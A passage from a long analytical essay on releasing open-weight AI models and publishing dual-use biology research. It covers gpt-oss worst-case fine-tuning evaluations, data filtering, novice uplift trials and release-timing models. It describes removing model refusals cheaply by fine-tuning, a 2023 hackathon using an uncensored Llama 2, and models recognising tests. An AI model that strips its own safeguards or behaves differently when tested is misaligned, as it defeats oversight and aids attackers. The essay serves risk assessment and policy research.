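OpenAI's closed model o3 was also the main standard of comparison. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

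On four biology tests that OpenAI ran itself, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. On four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols.

Retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though often only slightly. It matched Kimi K2 on one test and was within the margin of error of all three rivals on another. Wallace and colleagues also tested gpt-oss as released, without a browser, and found that some other open-weight model was already as good or nearly as good on most tests.

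For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, mostly from competitions. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Without hints, none of the models completed any of five simulated attacks on a network. They failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter an intruder who has to stay hidden on a live network.

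OpenAI researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. Their conclusion contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training dataset was small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their agent software was simple. More initial training, for example on the hazardous documents OpenAI filtered out, might have raised the scores. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for the steps at which an attacker would struggle.

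The rival models were tested without retraining, so their worst case is higher than their scores suggest. This strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what was already available, but it doesn't help establish how dangerous gpt-oss itself could become.

### What has changed since August 2025

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on successful runs by a forerunner of o3 and found that it did not get better at hacking. Attackers can now use much stronger models as teachers. Some of these have open weights, so an attacker can generate as many examples as their computing budget allows without any company noticing. The Llama projects show how much a good teacher can improve a model, but gpt-oss probably has less to gain because it had already had extensive reasoning training before its release.

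AI has also become much better at hacking. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues described the best models as well below expert attackers. A year later, an OpenAI model helped researchers find the attack on PHP. That model was newer, and its success doesn't show that gpt-oss could be trained to do the same. But smaller models have become good at related work. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B, which has less than a quarter as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, solved 70% to 79% of 445 software repairs, excluding the hardest ones. So the general failings that held gpt-oss back, such as mishandling tools, probably weren't due only to its size.

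The attacker's costs have probably fallen less. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites an estimate that the amount of AI computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same training would cost about a third less in December 2026 than in August 2025, not counting any savings from better methods.

The ceiling that OpenAI estimated for gpt-oss may well be too low by now, but newer open-weight models have also made gpt-oss less attractive to an attacker. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models lag 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that lag held, some open-weight models had reached o3's general level by the spring of 2026.

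### Do old weights still matter?

One view is that developers and regulators should judge an open-weight release by its training compute rather than by what the model can do on release day. Copies of the weights spread immediately and permanently, but what people can get the model to do will change. Later discoveries can therefore make a capability test out of date, but they don't change how much compute the model took to train.

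Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, add that further training keeps getting cheaper and easier to divide among many people. For example, when researchers trained GPT-3 further with a technique called LoRA, they got results similar to those of full fine-tuning while adjusting about one ten-thousandth as many parameters. People can also pool their computers or combine models they have trained separately.

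Heim and Koessler expect enhancements to keep improving, but think they are unlikely to make an old model as capable as one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Some enhancements work better on larger models, so the newest models would benefit most. They support compute thresholds, but only as a first filter for deciding which models should be tested properly, because compute is a crude guide to capability and an even cruder guide to risk.

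Heim and Koessler also suggest that regulators could leave a roughly tenfold margin for future enhancements. Epoch AI later estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking together produced about a tenfold gain, so one discovery could have used up the whole margin. This suggests that a single step can be large, but it doesn't refute Heim and Koessler's main claim, since a tenfold gain is far less than several generations of progress.

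An attacker will also abandon old weights once better ones are available. In December 2025 MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated that the training compute needed for a given ability would fall about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. If the requirement falls by a factor of A each year, an old model that took K times as much compute as a new one loses its lead after

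log K ÷ log A years.

With K = 100, the lead lasts about a year and a half at the central estimate, ten months at the fast end and 6.6 years at the slow end. The estimate presumably includes gains from better post-training, which can also improve old weights, so their lead may last somewhat longer. The decline in compute needed for a given capability also makes compute a poor long-term measure for new releases, because a threshold that catches a dangerous model today may miss an equally capable one next year.

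Llama's history fits the view that newer models soon make old ones irrelevant, since DeepSeek's R1 was available before Hermes 4, a retrained Llama. But this depended on DeepSeek's decision to publish R1. If the strongest reasoning models had all stayed closed, a retrained Llama might have been the best reasoning model anyone could download.

If governments or companies agreed to stop publishing weights once models became too dangerous, no newer open models would replace those already in circulation, and attackers would apply each new technique to the best of them. The argument that old weights become irrelevant is therefore reassuring only while more capable open models keep appearing, and those bring their own risks.

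### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss relied heavily on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing alternatives already make possible. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, withholding another protects hardly anybody and gives up real benefits. For example, Casper and colleagues mention that the release of R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

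The result depends on the models chosen for comparison. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with open-weight rivals and, in biology, with a version of o3 trained not to refuse, which stood in for what an attacker might get from o3 by tricking it. OpenAI can repair or withdraw o3, but nobody can recall the rivals' released weights. An open-weight model that only matches a closed one therefore still gives attackers a permanent copy of an ability that the closed model's owner could have taken away.

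The baseline also rises with every release. Let R0 be the risk from today's open-weight models and Rn the risk after n more releases. The total increase is the sum of the individual steps:

Rn − R0 = (R1 − R0) + (R2 − R1) + … + (Rn − R(n−1)).

Suppose the dangerous level on some test is 30 points above the score of today's best open-weight model, and every developer accepts a release that scores no more than 3 points above the best open-weight model at the time. Ten releases that each add 3 points would reach the dangerous level, even though no developer approved a large increase. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this possibility, and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

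Post-training enhancements make the problem harder because a new technique can raise the ability of every open-weight model at once, without a release to prompt a new safety judgment. The next developer will measure its model against the higher baseline and correctly find that it adds little to what existing models can do.

A developer can fairly reply that it controls only its own release and can't lower the baseline by itself. This is a good defence if its model adds no risk, but a weaker one if the model adds a little, because the next developer will include that addition in its baseline. Someone also has to judge the total risk, and no single developer is well placed to do that.

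### Leaving the hazardous text out

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes its dangerous knowledge harder to use, but the protection is weak. A developer can instead try to keep that knowledge out of the model, for example by removing text about dangerous pathogens before training begins. Models acquire most of their knowledge during initial training, and developers have found it hard to remove afterwards.

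The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) describes an experiment by the institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The researchers found that filtering training data can be more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, without significantly reducing performance. A few dozen training examples can undo current defences of the latter kind within minutes. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the model's training compute but also discarded many harmless documents.

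OpenAI limited the hazardous biology data used to train gpt-oss, but this seems to have had little effect on the model's biology ability. The company filtered out some hazardous text and used only about half as much material from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. They trained both models not to refuse and expected gpt-oss to do worse at biology, but the two did about equally well.

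This is a weak test of filtering, because half of the material remained. A model trained on fifty documents containing a fact, instead of a hundred, will probably still learn it. The two models may also have differed in other ways that affected their biology scores. Casper and colleagues suspect that filtering's success depends on details that developers often don't publish. They read the research as showing that removing a whole field of science gives more durable protection, while filtering works poorly for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity.

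Wallace and colleagues also find some reassurance in the result. Halving the biology data made so little difference that an attacker may not gain much by training the model on more of it. This inference is tentative because they don't report testing a larger amount.

Filtering training data can't keep out information that an attacker supplies later. Someone can give the model a textbook or connect it to the web. Wallace and colleagues got most of their improvement in biology from giving the model a browser and removing its refusals. An attacker can also train the model on another model's answers to add the missing knowledge, much as the Llama teams used R1's. Those answers could come from an old model whose developer never filtered its data. Casper and colleagues leave open whether a model can work out hazardous knowledge from harmless text. They also doubt that filtering can separate skills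 as closely linked as attacking software and defending it.

Filtering therefore keeps information out of attackers' reach only if they can't get it elsewhere. If the information is in the published literature, filtering makes misuse more expensive, but this protection will weaken as teaching the information to a model becomes cheaper. If a tenfold gain in resistance means the attacker must do ten times as much training, it will delay misuse no longer than any other tenfold increase in the cost of an attack.

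## Does published dual-use research become riskier as AI improves?

Keeping hazardous text out of a model's training data achieves little if anyone can find the same text in a journal. Biologists have published a good deal of dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results could also help someone cause serious harm. Most of them wanted to help doctors and governments prepare for disease. Nobody can take back a published paper, and its words stay the same, but more people may be able to understand it and act on it as AI improves.

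### Obstacles between a paper and its misuse

Biological attacks are rare partly because few people want to commit them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet the country's deadliest modern biological attack, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people. Someone with the motive but not the training faces several obstacles.

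| Obstacle | What AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Findings are scattered over many papers | Find and combine them | Gaps that no paper fills |
| Authors write for specialists | Explain the text and answer questions | A novice may not notice a wrong answer |
| Experiments fail for reasons that papers don't mention | Suggest likely causes | Someone has to see the problem and describe it well |
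| Laboratory work takes manual skill | Coach a beginner | Practice |
| The work needs materials, equipment and a suitable laboratory | Help with planning | The physical things, and the checks on who gets them |

AI threatens the first two obstacles most directly, because language models are good at finding, combining and explaining text. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes the virology literature as largely indecipherable to outsiders. Virologists didn't adopt their jargon for security, so it is a latent constraint of the kind Surden described.

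AI has the least effect on the last obstacle, which is making something harmful and releasing it. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) stress that getting information is only an early step in an attack. They cite an estimate that about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

People disagree most about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not convey. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a lack of skill, rather than of knowledge, as often the main barrier for an untrained person. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with pandemics, reply that tacit knowledge covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that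 a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented.

Jia and colleagues think the simplest kinds of misuse need only the easier skills. They point to the 7,500 students who enter an annual contest in engineering biology. But these students usually have teachers and a working laboratory, so their success shows less about what a person working alone could do.

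Models may also handle some tacit knowledge more easily than people do. Jasper Götting, another SecureBio researcher, suggested to Transformer that people call certain knowledge tacit because nobody can keep so many separate details in mind without years of experience. A model can keep track of those details and write them down, though it can't give someone steady hands.

### The 1918 and H5N1 decisions

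In 2005 researchers reconstructed the influenza virus that killed 50 to 100 million people in the 1918 pandemic, and published its genome. Shortly before publication, the US government asked a new panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to review the work, and the board supported publishing it. Supporters argued that learning why the virus was so deadly would help scientists prepare for the next pandemic. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy objected in the *New York Times* that the genome was essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction.

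A longer dispute began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference that his laboratory had made H5N1, a bird flu, contagious in mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team had reached a similar result with a different experiment. H5N1 had killed more than half of people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread reliably between people.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) describes the arguments over the bird flu research. Opponents thought the researchers were creating a danger, and that publishing the details would make it much easier for a malicious person to produce a damaging strain. Supporters replied that people who monitor bird flu needed to know which genetic changes to look for, since the virus might evolve them in nature.

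The board first recommended withholding the details. Officials could not find a workable way to share them only with researchers who needed them. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's, and both papers appeared that year. The board reasoned that the revised papers did not seem to contain information that would immediately enable dangerous misuse, a judgment based on what attackers could do in 2012.

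Some people did consider future tools. In 2003, Robert Carlson wrote about how fast biological technology was improving and spreading, and argued that censorship would only drive worrying research underground. Critics of both publications also expected the information to stay useful to attackers. But as far as the public record shows, neither decision included an estimate of how long it would remain sound or a date for reviewing it. The debate was about people who could already understand the papers, and hardly anyone seems to have asked what would happen if software could interpret them for everyone else.

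### Tests for deciding what to publish

Lewis and colleagues later proposed that researchers weigh a finding's "forecast hazard", the danger it may pose as technology changes, as well as its present danger. Their example is the published genome of a dangerous organism, which becomes more hazardous as making DNA gets cheaper. Doing so would identify some safety judgments that are likely to expire, provided someone can predict which technology will improve.

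Lewis and colleagues' other tests are about what a finding contributes. One concerns its marginal risk. Another treats a dangerous project as a puzzle in which the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, and any single piece matters less while many others are missing. They also advise particular care with information that can replace something an attacker lacks, such as money or skill. If nobody knows how hazardous a finding is, they recommend caution, because underestimating the danger has worse consequences than overestimating it.

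AI can change the results of these tests after publication. A paper that supplied part of what someone needs to cause harm becomes more hazardous when a model can help with the rest.

The risk of publishing a finding also depends on who the likely attackers are. A few sophisticated attackers could probably rediscover an easy finding by themselves, so publishing it gives them little, but publishing it can be risky if there are many unsophisticated attackers who would never have thought of it.

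*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers benefit if they can use the information and would not have learned it otherwise. Defenders benefit if the information is new to them, an effective defence exists, and they can get that defence to the people who need it.

Security researchers publish software flaws because a developer can often write a fix within weeks and send it out over the internet, although the PHP case shows that many systems never receive one. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so knowing how to make a new one may help attackers while giving defenders little they can use. If doctors can develop a treatment in reasonable time, the benefits of publishing may outweigh the risks.

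According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use its result but not to discover it themselves. Better AI probably enables some less skilled people to use a paper they could not have used before, and some experts to reach its result without it. Only the new users make an already public paper more dangerous. When a paper has not yet been published, the experts' ability to do without it is a reason to think that withholding it will achieve less.

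### The 2023 hackathon

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, tested whether an open-weight model would help people use published research on the 1918 virus. They chose that virus because it is unlikely to cause another severe pandemic. Modern strains descend from it, so most people have some immunity. After talking to virologists, the researchers estimated about a 95% chance that it would fail to spread. A better language model does not weaken this protection, because it comes from immunity rather than from people's ignorance.

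The 17 participants ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology. Each pretended to be a terrorist who was open about wanting the virus, and questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 for one to three hours. The ordinary version nearly always refused. Outside developers had spent about $200 retraining the other to answer anything. Participants could also search the web.

None of them obtained all the information the researchers considered necessary, though one came very close. The researchers got all of it from the retrained model in less than an hour, but they knew which questions to ask and which answers to ignore.

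Critics objected that the experiment had no control group using only the internet. Without one, nobody can tell whether participants learned more than they would have from a search engine. Gopal and colleagues answered that they never claimed the information was otherwise unattainable. They argued that a model helps people understand the information and judge whether a plan is feasible more quickly, and that future models would do this better. That prediction is reasonable, but the hackathon did not test it. The hackathon did show how cheaply someone can remove a model's refusals.

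Two larger studies soon added the missing comparison between groups with and without a language model. Peppin and colleagues report that the research organisation RAND compared attack plans from 45 participants, and that OpenAI ran a similar study with 100. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from the model. Both tested planning rather than laboratory work, and used models from 2023 and early 2024.

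### From test scores to the laboratory

In April 2025 SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems. They had written the questions with 57 virologists and designed them to be hard to answer with a search engine. Experts then answered questions in their own specialities that they had not helped to write. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI's model o3 did better than about 95% of these experts.

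The result suggests that much unwritten troubleshooting knowledge is available to anyone who asks the right question. But the test supplies a well-described problem and a list of possible answers, which a novice in a laboratory doesn't have. The test is also becoming less informative about newer models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology tests no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are mostly on the difficult tasks that remain.

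*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models, including o3, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

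Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Access to the model that had outscored most virologists on the written test thus produced no detectable improvement in completion rates. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. There were also signs of a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), a difference just short of statistical significance. More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

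Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how much such gains could matter. Suppose that AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that, without further precautions, the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 1.0% figure has a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%, so it is little more than an informed guess. Eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%, respectively.

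Hong and colleagues' trial can't quite exclude a gain of ten percentage points. The 95% interval for the core tasks extends to a success rate 2.62 times that of the internet group, or about 17% instead of 6.6%. The comparison is rough because most participants were undergraduates, and because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks.

Better models might also have changed the result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined one task that began with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer. The trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. The models had often given wrong advice. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41%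 of the 29.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect later trials to find a larger benefit. That seems likely for steps where bad advice was the obstacle, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

Models have also not mastered the judgment that experts acquire over years. In *LabBench* (September 2026), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon gave AI agents the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria. A one-sentence hint showed that they often had the relevant knowledge but had not applied it. The test has only 20 tasks and comes from a start-up that works in this field. The low scores are also less reassuring if Jia and colleagues are right that the simplest misuse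 doesn't need expert judgment.

Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nobody has published a similar trial with the models of late 2026, and models now improve faster than researchers can repeat such work.

Developers have to choose safeguards before they have clear evidence of how dangerous a model is. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with the safeguards it reserves for models that might give such help. Anthropic did not think the model needed the next level of protection, but said it was unsure how its test results translated into real-world danger.

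These determinations show what precautions each company thought sensible, but they don't measure what a novice could do. Transformer notes that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the results harder to interpret. The determinations are also weak evidence about later models, and both companies had released several by the autumn. A company's safeguards don't protect against an attacker who uses an open-weight model of similar ability.

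### "It is already public"

People often defend a publication, or an AI model that explains it, by saying that the information is already public. This is a good argument if the danger lies in a single fact, because anyone who wants that fact can look it up, and withholding another copy protects nobody.

The argument fails if an attacker needs many facts and has trouble bringing them together. Suppose that a plan needs n pieces of published information, and that a novice finds and correctly understands each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting all of them is

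p^n.

Suppose someone needs ten pieces of published research and has a 60% chance of finding and understanding each one. Their chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. If an AI model raises the chance for each piece to 90%, the chance of getting all ten rises to 35%, almost 60 times as high. Real pieces are not independent, and having all of them is still far from having a weapon. But the calculation shows why a modest improvement in searching and reading can matter so much. Scientists in Anthropic's interviews lost their anonymity in a similar way, when an agent could easily connect what they had said with public papers.

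The earlier RAND and OpenAI studies supported the argument, since people with a model planned no better than people with a search engine. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reported that novices with language models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The tasks differ from those in the earlier studies, so the two sets of results don't measure a trend. Still, for work on a computer, it is no longer safe to assume that a model adds nothing to a search engine.

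Papers that each add only a little risk can together add a lot, as with open-weight releases. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make.

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much potentially hazardous information scientists are making public. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists share work before journals review it. They searched these for words from official lists of dangerous organisms and techniques and found 2,361 matching papers. A language model, GPT-4.1, scored the 1,000 most recent matches and flagged 232.

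If the 23% rate held for the rest of the 2,361 papers, about 550 biology preprints would be flagged, or 1% of the collection, not 23%. That estimate depends heavily on which model scores the papers. When Sharma and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4.1, the average score fell from 1.16 to 0.19 out of 5. No panel of experts checked the flags, and a flag means only that an abstract touches on a sensitive subject, not that the paper would help anyone cause harm.

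The screening does show that a website could cheaply select papers for an expert to read before they go online. It would have to do this discreetly. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public argument over whether a paper should have appeared also helps malicious people find it.

### Managed access

Lewis and colleagues recommend looking for options between full publication and secrecy, such as checking who is asking for the information. Gopal and colleagues did this on a small scale by leaving most of their participants' conversations with the models out of their paper and considering requests case by case.

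A team led by Microsoft researchers used a more formal system for a paper published in *Science* in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order can use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Working only on computers, the team found that AI tools could redesign hazardous proteins so that some of this software no longer recognised them. Before publishing, the team helped the software's makers improve it, and the updated versions caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work.

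The paper describes the problem and the fix, but a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and methods. Researchers apply by explaining who they are and why they need the material, and get access according to how sensitive the material is. Officials failed to find such an arrangement for the H5N1 papers in 2012.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this finding was more like a software flaw than a new virus, because defenders could write and distribute a fix. But the fix helps only when somebody screens the order. Transformer reported in February 2026 that no US law required DNA makers to screen anything, although two senators had just introduced a bill that would.

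Other proposals would apply managed access more widely. Sharma and colleagues want researchers to publish summaries openly but control access to the riskiest methods. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, recommends that developers of specialised biological AI tools limit the riskier ones to verified users. Most of these tools are already open source, and RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that the more dangerous ones are no less accessible than the others.

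In early 2026 a group of researchers proposed in *Science* to grade pathogen data by "biosecurity data levels", much as laboratories have biosafety levels. Most biological data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to the data most likely to teach an AI model how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Like filtering, this aims to keep dangerous abilities out of new models, but it would restrict access to the data instead of relying on every developer to filter it out. It can't help with data that people have already copied.

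Managed access protects research by controlling who can see the sensitive details, rather than relying on those details being hard to use, so the holder can tighten the rules when attackers' tools improve. The protection ends if someone with access leaks the material or a better model can work out the missing details from the published summary.

Restricting access makes science slower and less equal. Other researchers can't easily check a result if they have to apply for the data, and a reviewer may find it easier to approve a famous university than a small laboratory in a country where the disease is spreading. Someone also has to pay for the reviews as long as the material remains sensitive.

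Delaying publication can also be dangerous. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to stop. They withheld its genetic sequence until a treatment existed, which also limited the number of laboratories that could work on one. Other laboratories eventually received the organism, and their tests, published in 2016, contradicted the original finding about the antitoxins.

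## How can a release decision allow for future capability?

The US biosecurity board judged the H5N1 papers by what attackers could do in 2012, but copies will still exist in 2040, when attackers will probably have better tools. Anyone planning an irrevocable release therefore has to ask both whether it is safe now and how much harm it will probably cause over its whole life.

### Adding up the harm

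The expected harm is a sum over the years after release:

expected harm = Σ P(t) × H(t) × U(t).

Here P(t) is the chance that an attack is feasible in year t, H(t) is the harm it would do that year if nobody defended against it, and U(t) is the share of that harm that defences fail to stop. The assessment counts only marginal risk, which is the risk that the release adds.

P(t) rises as attacks get easier to carry out. H(t) may fall as secrets go out of date, and U(t) falls if defenders catch up. The table gives invented figures for a release that could do 100 units of harm in any year.

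| Year | Chance the attack is feasible | Share defences fail to stop | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| 3 | 30% | 70% | 21 |
| 4 | 60% | 40% | 24 |
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 9 |

A careful test on release day would correctly find no danger, but the expected harm over five years is 63. Most of that harm falls in years three and four, when the attack has become fairly likely and defences are still incomplete.

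Suppose the release also brings benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, and defences stop all the harm after year five. The total value is then 100 − 63 = 37, so releasing now is better than never releasing, though releasing later might be better still.

### Why a worthwhile release can be worth delaying

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness before anyone knows how much people will come to value it. They showed that because development can't be undone, developing now can be a mistake even if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. An owner who waits can still develop the land after learning more, and the value of keeping that choice open is called option value. Claude Henry independently published a similar result the same year.

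Suppose a release would bring benefits of 10 a year for two years. There is a 20% chance that a new capability will appear and make the release cause harm of 100 in the second year. By the start of that year, everyone will know whether it has appeared.

| Choice | Year one | Year two, if safe (80%) | Year two, if unsafe (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 10 | −90 | 0 |
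| Wait, then release only if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Give controlled access at half the benefit, then open fully if safe | 5 | 10 | 5 | 14 |

Someone who considers only releasing now or never releasing will be indifferent, since both are worth 0. Waiting is worth 8 because it avoids the bad outcome and loses only one year's benefit. Controlled access is worth more because it brings some benefit in the meantime and the releaser can keep the controls if the danger appears.

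If p is the chance of the dangerous capability, releasing now is worth 20 − 100p and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − p). Waiting is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. When p is between 11% and 20%, releasing now has a positive expected value but is still the wrong choice, as Arrow and Fisher found for the wilderness.

This result depends on learning something during the delay. If nobody could tell in year two whether the capability had appeared, releasing then would have an average benefit of 10 and an average harm of 20, so the releaser would never release and waiting would be worth nothing. A releaser who delays therefore needs a plan for finding out whether the capability has appeared, such as having researchers attack the material in private.

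The value of controlled access also depends on whether the controls work. The danger has a 20% chance of appearing, and a failure of the controls at that point reduces the value by 100. If the chance of such a failure is q, the expected value of controlled access falls by 20q. Controlled access is then better than waiting only if q is below 30%.

### When a rival may release first

Waiting is less attractive if someone else may release the same thing. Let r be the chance that a rival releases an equivalent during the first year, after which one's own release adds no harm. If the rival does so, releasing now is worth the full 20 in benefits, and waiting is worth 10. If the rival doesn't, the values are 0 and 8 as before. On average:

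- Releasing now is worth 20r.
- Waiting is worth 10r + 8 × (1 − r) = 8 + 2r.

Waiting is the best option only if r is below 4/9, or about 44%. Controlled access is worth 14 + r, because the developer can open access fully once the rival has released, and it is better than releasing now until r reaches about 74%. A developer who fears being overtaken therefore has more reason to offer controlled access than to publish at once.

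The 4/9 figure assumes that an early release brings its full benefit in the first year whatever the rival does. If the rival's version would have served the same users throughout, releasing early adds nothing in that case. Waiting is then better at any r below 1.

The reasoning can also be self-fulfilling. Two developers may each release because each expects the other to. If their models are close substitutes, the public gets the benefit of 10 a year only once, so the total value is 0 if both release, compared with 8 if both wait.

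AI companies have increasingly accepted the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks. In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2023) excluded other companies' language models from its baseline for measuring danger, to avoid a race to the bottom. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to go ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' models pose similar risks. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies on that argument, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

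Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic has promised to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and if it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The promise lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the example's terms, Anthropic commits to waiting only when r is low.

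OpenAI has made a similar allowance. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with even a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its previous policy ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them.

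These policies mostly concern models that the companies run on their own computers. A company can withdraw such a model if the rival's release never comes or the danger turns out worse than expected, but it can't recall published weights if its guess about r was wrong.

### How cryptographers plan for later attackers

Cryptographers have long chosen protections meant to last until a future date. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul asked how long a key must be to stay safe until a given year. They started from DES, an American encryption standard with 56-bit keys, and assumed it was adequate for business use in 1982. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try.

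They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, which requires two-thirds of a bit a year, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years, which requires another tenth. The key length needed in year y is therefore about

56 + (y − 1982) × (2/3 + 1/10) bits.

For 2030 this gives 93 bits. A 128-bit key, a common choice today, would last until the mid-2070s on the same assumptions.

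RSA keys need a further allowance, because mathematicians keep finding better ways to attack them. Lenstra and Verheul assumed, based on past progress, that new methods would halve the work of an attack every 18 months, and arrived at keys of about 2,500 bits for 2030. They could plan for this rate without knowing what the discoveries would be.

A steady trend can't allow for a sudden jump, such as the arrival of a large quantum computer. For that case, the mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule. Let x be how long the information must stay secret, y how long it will take to move to a new encryption scheme, and z how long until attackers can break the present one. There is trouble if

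x + y > z.

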